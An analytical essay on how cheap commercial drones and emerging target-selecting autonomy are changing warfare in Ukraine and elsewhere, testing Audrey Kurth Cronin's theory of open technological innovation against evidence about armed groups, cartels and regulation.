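Kramer reports that on 6 July 2026 Russian operators sent a small drone towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, and that near the end of its flight it selected its own target, most likely propane tanks. It hit a wall first and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with a system for selecting its own target killing civilians.

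Investigators found small Nvidia computers in the wreckage of Russian drones, but a computer alone is weak evidence of autonomy, because software that assists a pilot needs one too. The drones had no antennas, so a pilot could not have controlled them by radio, but they could have been flying to fixed coordinates. The strongest evidence is the code, which Ukrainian officials say showed what kinds of object the drone could recognise and attack. Nvidia confirmed the make of the computer from photographs, but only the Ukrainian side has described the code. According to *NYT* (2026), a summary by the Russian news site Meduza, the photographs show hardware from two other drones, and the New York Times article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians. Yildirim (2026) notes in *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* that Russia has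 not publicly acknowledged the incident.

Even by Ukraine's account, the drone had little autonomy, because people chose the city, the petrol station and the kind of object to attack, and the drone made only the final selection. It missed, and some of the other drones Russia tested failed to explode. Ukraine has also tested target-selecting drones in Crimea, according to its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov, with no reported deaths.

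### Swarms and masses

In a 2014 report quoted by The Nation (2024), the military analyst Paul Scharre defined swarming as "cooperative behavior among distributed elements that gives rise to a coherent, intelligent whole", though people often call any large number of drones a swarm. Drones in a swarm exchange information and divide the work among themselves, whereas each drone in a mass has its own pilot or preset route, and people do any coordinating. CNAS (2024), the Washington think tank that published Scharre's report, found that both sides in Ukraine were flying drones in "stacks", which several operators coordinated through software or ordinary communications. A stack is a well-organised mass that still needs all its operators.

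Small swarms have appeared since then. Firstpost's *Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how to attack Russian military* (2025) relays reports from September 2025 of three Ukrainian drones that decided for themselves when and how to attack Russian forces. The Cipher Brief, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that swarm software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer has been used more than 100 times, with three to eight drones each time. These groups are far smaller than most people imagine a swarm to be, but drones that decide among themselves when to attack fit Scharre's definition.

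A drone can be fully autonomous without belonging to a swarm. The drone that killed the three civilians in Zaporizhzhia was flying in a group of about six. Meduza reports that none of them was transmitting radio signals, so they were probably a small mass of autonomous drones flying without coordinating as a swarm would.

The largest drone operations by armed groups were also masses of drones rather than swarms. There is no sign that the drones the Islamic State flew over Iraqi troops, or those Hamas used on 7 October 2023, coordinated with one another. People flew them and planned the timing. Reports of a "swarm" attack by an armed group usually establish only that many drones arrived at once, which witnesses can see. Investigators would need the software, the wreckage or a record of the signals to show that the drones were cooperating.

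As of late 2026, no true swarm attack by an armed group appears to be on record. Broekaert and Clarke, whose research runs to April 2026, still treat an Islamic State swarm as a hypothetical "Gray Swan", a very harmful event that analysts can foresee but think unlikely. They write mainly about jihadists, so they could have missed a case elsewhere. They imagine an attack by dozens or hundreds of semi-autonomous drones, which might be a mass attack rather than a swarm unless the drones worked together.

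### What armed groups do with AI

Clara Broekaert and Colin Clarke use Cronin's theory to explain which technologies extremists adopt. They apply it to the attack in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025, in which a man inspired by the Islamic State drove a truck into a crowd. He had scouted the area with smart glasses, used peer-to-peer rental services and chosen an electric truck, perhaps because it was quiet. All three were easy for the public to obtain, as the theory would predict, though killing people with a truck required no new technology.

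Broekaert and Clarke nonetheless argue against the assumption that terrorists always adopt new technology quickly and to devastating effect. In the Islamic State's online networks, they found that supporters used AI mainly for propaganda images, translation and news bulletins with artificial presenters. In June 2025 the magazine of the group's Afghan branch declared AI a personal religious duty, then retracted the claim. The magazine's advice on using chatbots included ideas for a modest-fashion business. Some supporters discussed having a chatbot write code for attack drones, but they shared no code in the conversations Broekaert and Clarke could see, although private channels may contain more.

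The closest to a real case comes from the Sahel, where al-Qaeda's affiliate JNIM flies drones. Broekaert and Clarke cite a July 2025 paper in which Niccola Milnes and Rida Lyammouri inferred from recent improvements in JNIM's drones that the group may already be using open-source AI to help modify them. Such improvements could equally come from practice, better commercial products or outside help, and Broekaert and Clarke say more evidence is needed. Even if the inference is right, using AI to modify a drone is different from flying one that selects its own targets.

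Broekaert and Clarke conclude that AI makes the worst scenarios more severe but the likely ones only moderately so. Their forecast covers the near term, and they admit that early failures by terrorists often lead to later success. They also quote the analyst Daveed Gartenstein-Ross, who had dismissed early warnings about drones. He and others had pictured terrorists trying to copy the American Predator, a large military drone, while the Islamic State was adapting small ones. Someone who expects armed groups to copy Ukraine's most advanced systems could make the same mistake.

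### Will autonomy spread from armies to armed groups?

Those who expect autonomy to spread soon can point to the price and availability of the parts. The computers in the Russian drones cost a few hundred dollars. Nvidia told Yildirim that it sells them to students, developers and startups and cannot track them after sale. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Ukrainian intelligence found the same model in a new Russian cruise missile, with markings dating it to March 2025, well after Western export restrictions began. If sanctions cannot keep such computers from Russia, they are unlikely to stop a group whose members can buy them in other countries. The Hoover Institution essay argues that converging technologies will give insurgents and terrorists cheap, long-range autonomous weapons.

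Armed groups may also need less from the technology than armies do. Broekaert and Clarke quote the analyst Brian Fishman, who points out that groups willing to accept imprecise targeting can make do with less sophisticated AI. The drone in the Zaporizhzhia attack missed its target and killed three passers-by, which was a technical failure for an army testing a guidance system but would have counted as a success for a terrorist.

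However, cheap parts did not make the Russian drones reliable, even though Russia had engineers, factories and a war to test them in, and had been working on them since at least May. Researchers on terrorism distinguish explicit knowledge, which can be taught through a manual, from tacit knowledge, which comes only from practice. Broekaert and Clarke give an example from the battle of Mosul. The Islamic State had become expert at building car bombs, but their quality fell towards the end of the battle in 2017, mainly because so many of its skilled engineers were dead. The designs were no secret by then, but the group had lost the people who knew how to build from them. A group under such pressure would find it even harder to develop and test software.

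Most groups also have less reason than an army to want full autonomy. Russia and Ukraine are trying to remove the pilot because each side jams the other's signals and hunts its pilots. Both problems are smaller for a group facing police or a poorly equipped army, and a human pilot is cheap and adapts well. A drone with no link to its operator also sends back no video, and the Islamic State values video for propaganda. Broekaert and Clarke expect first-person-view drones to appeal to the group because they supply it. They think some techniques from Ukraine will reach Islamic State branches in Somalia, the Sahel and Afghanistan, but that the group may find simple piloted attack drones more efficient.

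The argument from skill and motive seems stronger for most groups over the next few years. It would weaken quickly if target recognition came ready-made, as steady flight did with the quadcopter, because a group that bought such a drone or got one from a state would not need its own engineers. The Houthis are more likely to be early users than a small terrorist cell, since they have a state supplier, their own production and enemies with modern defences.

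## How cheap drones change war: Ukraine and the problem of control

Cronin's argument about armed groups is part of a wider argument about how technology changes war. In *Technology and Strategic Surprise*, she suggested that the next big thing in warfare might be "a bunch of little things used by ordinary people in new ways". She thought surprises were now more likely to come from commercial products, and that armies would have to adapt to them because they could not out-invent commercial companies.

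Cronin did not think that technology wins wars by itself. According to Spindel in the roundtable by Law and colleagues, *Power to the People* warns that technology is not strategy and does not imply a particular strategy. The 2020 article takes its examples from the Second World War. Germany began the war with more advanced radar than Britain but used it poorly, while Britain built radar into every part of its air defence. The US Navy had trained its submarine commanders to stay hidden and rely on sonar, which prepared them poorly to chase fast Japanese merchant convoys. Sonar directed only 31 of 4,873 known American submarine attacks, and the navy removed 30 per cent of its submarine commanders in 1942.

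Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 soon tested both ideas. That spring, in the Council on Foreign Relations interview *War in the Digital Age, With Audrey Kurth Cronin*, she called drones very important but warned against getting "too breathless", because much of the fighting relied on old-fashioned artillery and tanks. She valued the Switchblade, a small American one-way attack drone, mainly for its effect on Russian morale.

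### Ukraine's network

Her fullest account of the war appeared in August 2023. In *Open Source Technology and Public-Private Innovation Are the Key to Ukraine's Strategic Resilience*, Cronin (2023) argued that analysts paid too much attention to single weapons, including small drones. She attributed Ukraine's advantage to a cluster of commercial and military technologies, which conscripts and civilians combined faster than the Russians could. She described four stages: collecting data, connecting the people and machines that hold it, analysing it and acting on it.

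Ukraine collects battlefield data through satellites, phones and drones. In the first month of the invasion, 260,000 people reported Russian activity through the government app Diia, according to the ministry behind it. By May 2022, Ukraine had fielded 6,000 commercial drones for surveillance. A year later, the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, estimated that Ukraine was losing 10,000 drones a month. SpaceX's Starlink satellites and hundreds of mobile and internet providers connect the units. Software sorts the reports, helps identify people and vehicles, and combines the results into a shared picture of the battlefield, which commanders see on a Ukrainian system called Delta. Other software passes targets to units that can hit them. By November 2022, Delta had been credited with destroying at least 1,500 targets.

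Suppose a villager photographs Russian vehicles and sends the picture through an app. A chatbot checks the time and place and files the report with thousands of others. Satellite images or a drone may confirm it. The vehicles appear on the map at headquarters, and a commander decides whether to attack them and with what. A drone could take the first picture and also carry out the attack, but the process can work without one.

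Cronin's most detailed real example involves no drone. Molfar, an open-source intelligence company, took two and a half hours to locate a Russian brigade's base using journalists' images on the messaging service Telegram and Google's maps. Ukraine hit the brigade a month later with an American-supplied rocket system. Despite the fast analysis, the attack had to wait and depended on a conventional weapon from a foreign government.

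The 6,000 drones were a stock, while the 10,000 were monthly losses, so together the figures show how quickly the war grew and how fast it used up drones, but not how much the drones achieved. The total for Delta also does not show how many of the 1,500 targets Ukraine would have hit without Delta.

Cronin's claim that the whole cluster matters more than the drone has held up better than anything else in her article, and later research supports it. Matlack, Schwartz and Gill (2025), who interviewed people in Ukraine, credit an "ecosystem" of soldiers, volunteers, charities and drone schools. In RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine*, an analyst attributes Ukraine's recent improvement partly to better use of drones, but much more to better coordination of drones with infantry and artillery.

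### The advice to Ukraine's allies

Cronin published the article nearly three months into Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive, which she thought was a mistake. Russia had three times Ukraine's population and could replace its losses, whereas Ukraine's strength was its public will, which heavy casualties would wear down. She wanted the allies to help Ukraine innovate faster rather than expect conscripts to master Western-style combined arms, in which tanks, infantry, artillery and aircraft fight together. She pointed them to Brave1, a portal the Ukrainian government opened in April 2023 to connect companies with the armed forces.

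The offensive stalled well short of the Sea of Azov, which is consistent with Cronin's warning. But its difficulties were already visible when she wrote, and nobody can say how Ukraine would have done if its allies had used the money and training differently. She may also have drawn too sharp a contrast between combined arms and innovation. RUSI's analyst describes the improvement on the Ukrainian side as "a more combined arms approach", which means that Ukraine got more from its drones by fighting that way. The allies have since taken up part of her advice. *Control War Drones From Any City* (2025), from the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, describes a joint initiative with the European Union for exchanging technology, testing it in battle and funding start-ups.

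Cronin underestimated Russia, an authoritarian state that learned to use cheap drones on a large scale within two years of her article. She acknowledged that Russian soldiers were buying drones and copying Ukrainian tactics, but wrote that their superiors sometimes suppressed these efforts and that Russia lacked a mobilised, tech-savvy population. By mid-2025, Russian drones threatened all the roads into Pokrovsk and two other towns, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations Are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction*. Ukraine was putting nets over highways and had trouble delivering medical aid.

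Both armies also moved from buying drones to manufacturing them. The most common type became the first-person-view quadcopter, which costs $200 to $1,000 on average, according to *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Michael Horowitz, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Autonomous Ukraine*, writes of millions of drones over the battlefield. Governments now pay for most of them, and factories build them for war from parts sold worldwide. Cronin argues that the private inventions of the nineteenth century similarly fed the "vast killing machines" of the First World War. In both cases, tinkerers started ahead, but states overtook them with money and factories. Any advantage that armed groups gain from open innovation may therefore not last.

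Operation Spiderweb, on 1 June 2025, only partly supports Cronin's remark about little things. Ukrainian agents smuggled small drones into Russia and used them against strategic bombers at air bases far from the front. WhoWhatWhy's *Small Drones, Big Consequences* puts the price of a drone at $500 and that of a bomber at $100 million. The comparison leaves out the agents, intelligence and long secret preparation, which cost far more than the drones and which few armed groups could match.

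The podcast's guest, David Shlapak of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, said that RAND had warned nearly thirty years earlier of remotely piloted attacks on air bases. He thought the US military knew of the danger but gave other programmes priority. He added that the attack risked escalation because the bombers were part of Russia's nuclear deterrent, although Russia depends much more on missiles.

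### Have drones transformed war?

CNAS's *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024) concluded that drones had changed the battlefield in Ukraine only incrementally. Most were small, so their effects were local, and most still had human pilots and were not connected by a broad network. Each side also countered the other's innovations too quickly for either to gain a decisive edge. The lack of a broad network is hard to reconcile with Cronin's description of Ukraine's digital system as "seamless", but it does not contradict her main point, because people can pool drone footage even if the drones exchange nothing with one another.

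An essay in Foreign Affairs attributes the drones' success to the particular conditions of this war. Both armies lost much of their armour and many of their best units early on, and neither controls the air. Since mid-2023 neither has managed large-scale combined-arms manoeuvre, so small groups of infantry probe fixed lines through minefields, where cheap quadcopters work very well. An army that controlled the air and moved quickly might suffer much less from drones.

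Horowitz takes the opposite view, that mass use of drones is "fundamentally transforming the way that countries fight". CSET's *What Drones Can—and Cannot—Do on the Battlefield* (2025) summarises a July 2025 article in which he, Lauren Kahn and Joshua Schwartz argued that recent Ukrainian and Israeli drone operations marked a turning point. Israel has a powerful air force and was not in a stalemate like Ukraine's, so its case suggests that drones are worth having even in more favourable conditions, though not that they could replace its aircraft.

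By 2026 it was hard to argue that drones mattered only in Ukraine. Bateman and Feldstein (2026), in *Every War Is Now a Drone War*, call them a defining weapon in Gaza and Sudan as well. Shlapak doesn't think that tanks or crewed aircraft are obsolete, but he says that units as small as a battalion, or even a company, now move at great risk. Drones have transformed how soldiers move, hide and supply themselves, but they have not decided the war in Ukraine, which was still going on in the summer of 2026. It is not clear that the side with better drones will win.

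The balance between attack and defence is also still shifting. CNAS (2026) argues that commercial technology has made attacking cheaper and defending more expensive, since a soldier can disable a $5 million tank with a commercial drone and a $500 payload. But defensive skill is spreading too, and Defense One's *'It's drones fighting drones'* (2026) reports that Ukraine has sent hundreds of counter-drone experts to help the United States and four Gulf states counter one-way attack drones.

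Cronin's later remarks place her between the two camps. After the Hamas attack of October 2023, she said that technology was changing warfare, though not necessarily "in the ways that most techno-optimists think it will" (Politico, quoted in The Jewish Independent's *We just saw the future of war*, 2023). She named three areas in which weaker groups gain: media, physical reach and systems integration (the ability to communicate well within the group). In FLYING's *Deadly Siege Marks Hamas' Effective Use of Combat Drone Swarm*, she said that Israel's drones were far more sophisticated than those of Hamas. Better drones had not protected Israel, which fits her earlier warning that technology is no substitute for strategy.

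### Who has copied Ukraine?

In her 2023 article Cronin also predicted that some of those watching Ukraine, "from individual criminals to authoritarian regimes", would use open technologies against innocent targets. This was a safe forecast, because it had no date and covered almost every kind of actor. Russia has fulfilled the part about regimes, most strikingly when its AI-guided drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. *Sudan's drone war* (Bellini, 2026) describes drones as the deadliest weapon against civilians in the conflict between Sudan's army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces. That is the kind of harm Cronin feared, but it is not evidence that either side learned its methods from Ukraine.

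Laje and Taylor write in *Hamas' UAV Adoption and Tunnel Innovations Challenge IDF in Asymmetrical Warfare* that Hamas learned from watching the war in Ukraine, but an article that Mahajan (2023) reposted argues that Russia and Ukraine learned to use small drones from armed groups. The dates favour the second account for the basic idea, because the Islamic State was dropping munitions from quadcopters more than five years before the full-scale invasion. Hamas could still have learned later refinements from Ukraine, though Laje and Taylor themselves trace its drone development over more than a decade.

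Mexican cartels provide the best evidence of knowledge transfer from Ukraine, although they were smuggling drugs with drones as early as 2010, according to Small Wars Journal. The same article distinguishes dissemination, in which information spreads, from knowledge transfer, in which people adopt and use it. Because anyone can watch Ukrainian drone footage, evidence of transfer has to come from changes in what the cartels do.

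Mexican cartels have begun to acquire drone technology used in Ukraine. In October 2026, Bunker (2026) documented two seizures in the state of Sinaloa that included first-person-view drones and fibre-optic equipment, which links a drone to its pilot by cable. Fibre-optic drones are a recent innovation from the Ukrainian front. It is not clear from the seizures how the cartels learned to use them.

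Cartels may have gained some of their drone skills through members who joined the war in Ukraine. *Crime by Drone* (2025), from the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (GI-TOC), cites reports that a cartel member went to Ukraine to learn drone piloting in its International Legion, a force of foreign volunteers. Bensman's *How the Drug Lords Learned Drone War in Ukraine* (2026), a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, relays European press reports that Mexican and Colombian cartels had infiltrated Ukraine's military. Both rely on reporting by others and neither indicates how many people were involved, so the seized equipment is firmer evidence than these accounts.

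There is more forecasting than evidence about how the war will affect terrorists. Two articles in CTC Sentinel, *On the Horizon* and *Moving Targets*, predict that it will increase drone terrorism, because it has shown what cheap aircraft can do and made their use seem normal. Hezbollah's recent use of first-person-view drones suggests that this prediction may be right for large groups with territory and money. Cartels and Hezbollah can afford to train pilots and lose aircraft, but a small cell cannot.

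### The problem of control

According to *Critical Crossroads* (Regan 2026), a central theme of the three series of talks Cronin moderated at her institute in the 2025–26 academic year was that innovation moves faster than the institutions meant to govern it. In 2020 and 2021, she proposed that technology companies adopt clear ethical principles and remember that people often use inventions regardless of the inventor's intentions. She also called for "smart regulations" to secure internet-connected devices, protect privacy and personal data, and prevent mass hacking of databases. In 2023 she added that democracies should teach the public digital skills, including how to resist psychological manipulation, long before a war begins.

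In the roundtable she described her general approach as a "middle way" between authoritarian states, which repress their citizens in the name of control, and the United States, which in her view neglects the need to protect people from dangerous individuals and small groups. Few democrats would object to that, but it doesn't specify what a government should do about drones. Her 2020 list of regulations is mostly about data and connected devices, and nothing in it would limit who can buy a quadcopter.

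In the same roundtable, Deborah Avant challenged the core of the theory. She argued that low cost, ease of use, portability and many possible purposes make a technology attractive to killers but also useful to everybody else, including climate activists and people building apps to contain a pandemic. Avant agreed with Cronin that technology can be regulated without being strangled, but thought this was not enough, because policymakers, as Cronin admits, lack technical skill, and a clumsy rule could do more harm than good. Avant also thought that the book relied too much on states, which can themselves abuse technology or serve narrow interests. She wanted a bigger role for bodies in which companies, civil society groups and academics work together.

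Cronin answered that her book was about non-state groups, and that it did criticise governments, including China's for digital repression and America's for its treatment of immigrants in 1919. She said she did not regard states as the only governors of technology, and quoted her book's conclusion that the answer is "not necessarily more traditional security". In this reply, she deals fairly well with the complaint about states but does not explain how a rule could stop dangerous users of a cheap, simple, versatile product without also stopping useful ones.

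Her praise for Ukraine two years later strengthens Avant's objection. The features she admired there, "simple to use, multi-use, and off the shelf", come almost word for word from her criteria for lethal empowerment. Strict limits on commercial drones in 2022 might have kept some from the Islamic State's successors, but they would also have hindered the Ukrainians who fielded 6,000 of them in three months. An exemption for friendly governments would only partly solve this, because volunteers and charities were so important to Ukraine's effort. Public education has a similar drawback, because some people who learn to build and adapt drones will misuse them.

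Relying on companies to act responsibly also has problems. Cronin notes that SpaceX tried to stop Ukraine from using Starlink for offensive operations, though Ukrainian troops reported only minor disruption. A company that restricts the military use of its product may be acting responsibly, but this restriction applied to the country under attack. In her 2022 interview, Cronin considered four policies that technology companies could follow in wartime: defend free speech, serve their users, obey local law or take sides on principle. She found serious drawbacks in all four and called the companies inexperienced and in many cases naive. Her criticisms are a good reason to doubt that companies can decide for themselves who should have drones or satellite links.

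International rules look no more promising. Global ECCO's *Rogues with Robots* reports that many states resist binding limits on new weapons, partly because armed groups would ignore them. National controls have gaps too. Small Wars Journal reported in a March 2026 headline that sellers on the Chinese marketplace Alibaba were offering to deliver copies of the Shahed, an Iranian one-way attack drone, to Russia despite China's export controls. If a government as powerful as China's cannot keep a military design off an open marketplace, it would have even less chance of controlling sales of hobby quadcopters.

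A narrower approach would regulate dangerous buyers instead of the product. NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, argues in Small Wars Journal's *Cartel Drone Operations & Related Supply Chains* (2026) that detecting and defeating drones is not enough, because cartels treat them as commodities. It looks for points where cartels depend on commercial markets, logistics networks and technical experts. Investigators could put pressure on those points without affecting wedding photographers or Ukrainian volunteers. The method would work much better against cartels, which buy in bulk and need regular suppliers, than against a lone attacker who buys one drone in a shop.
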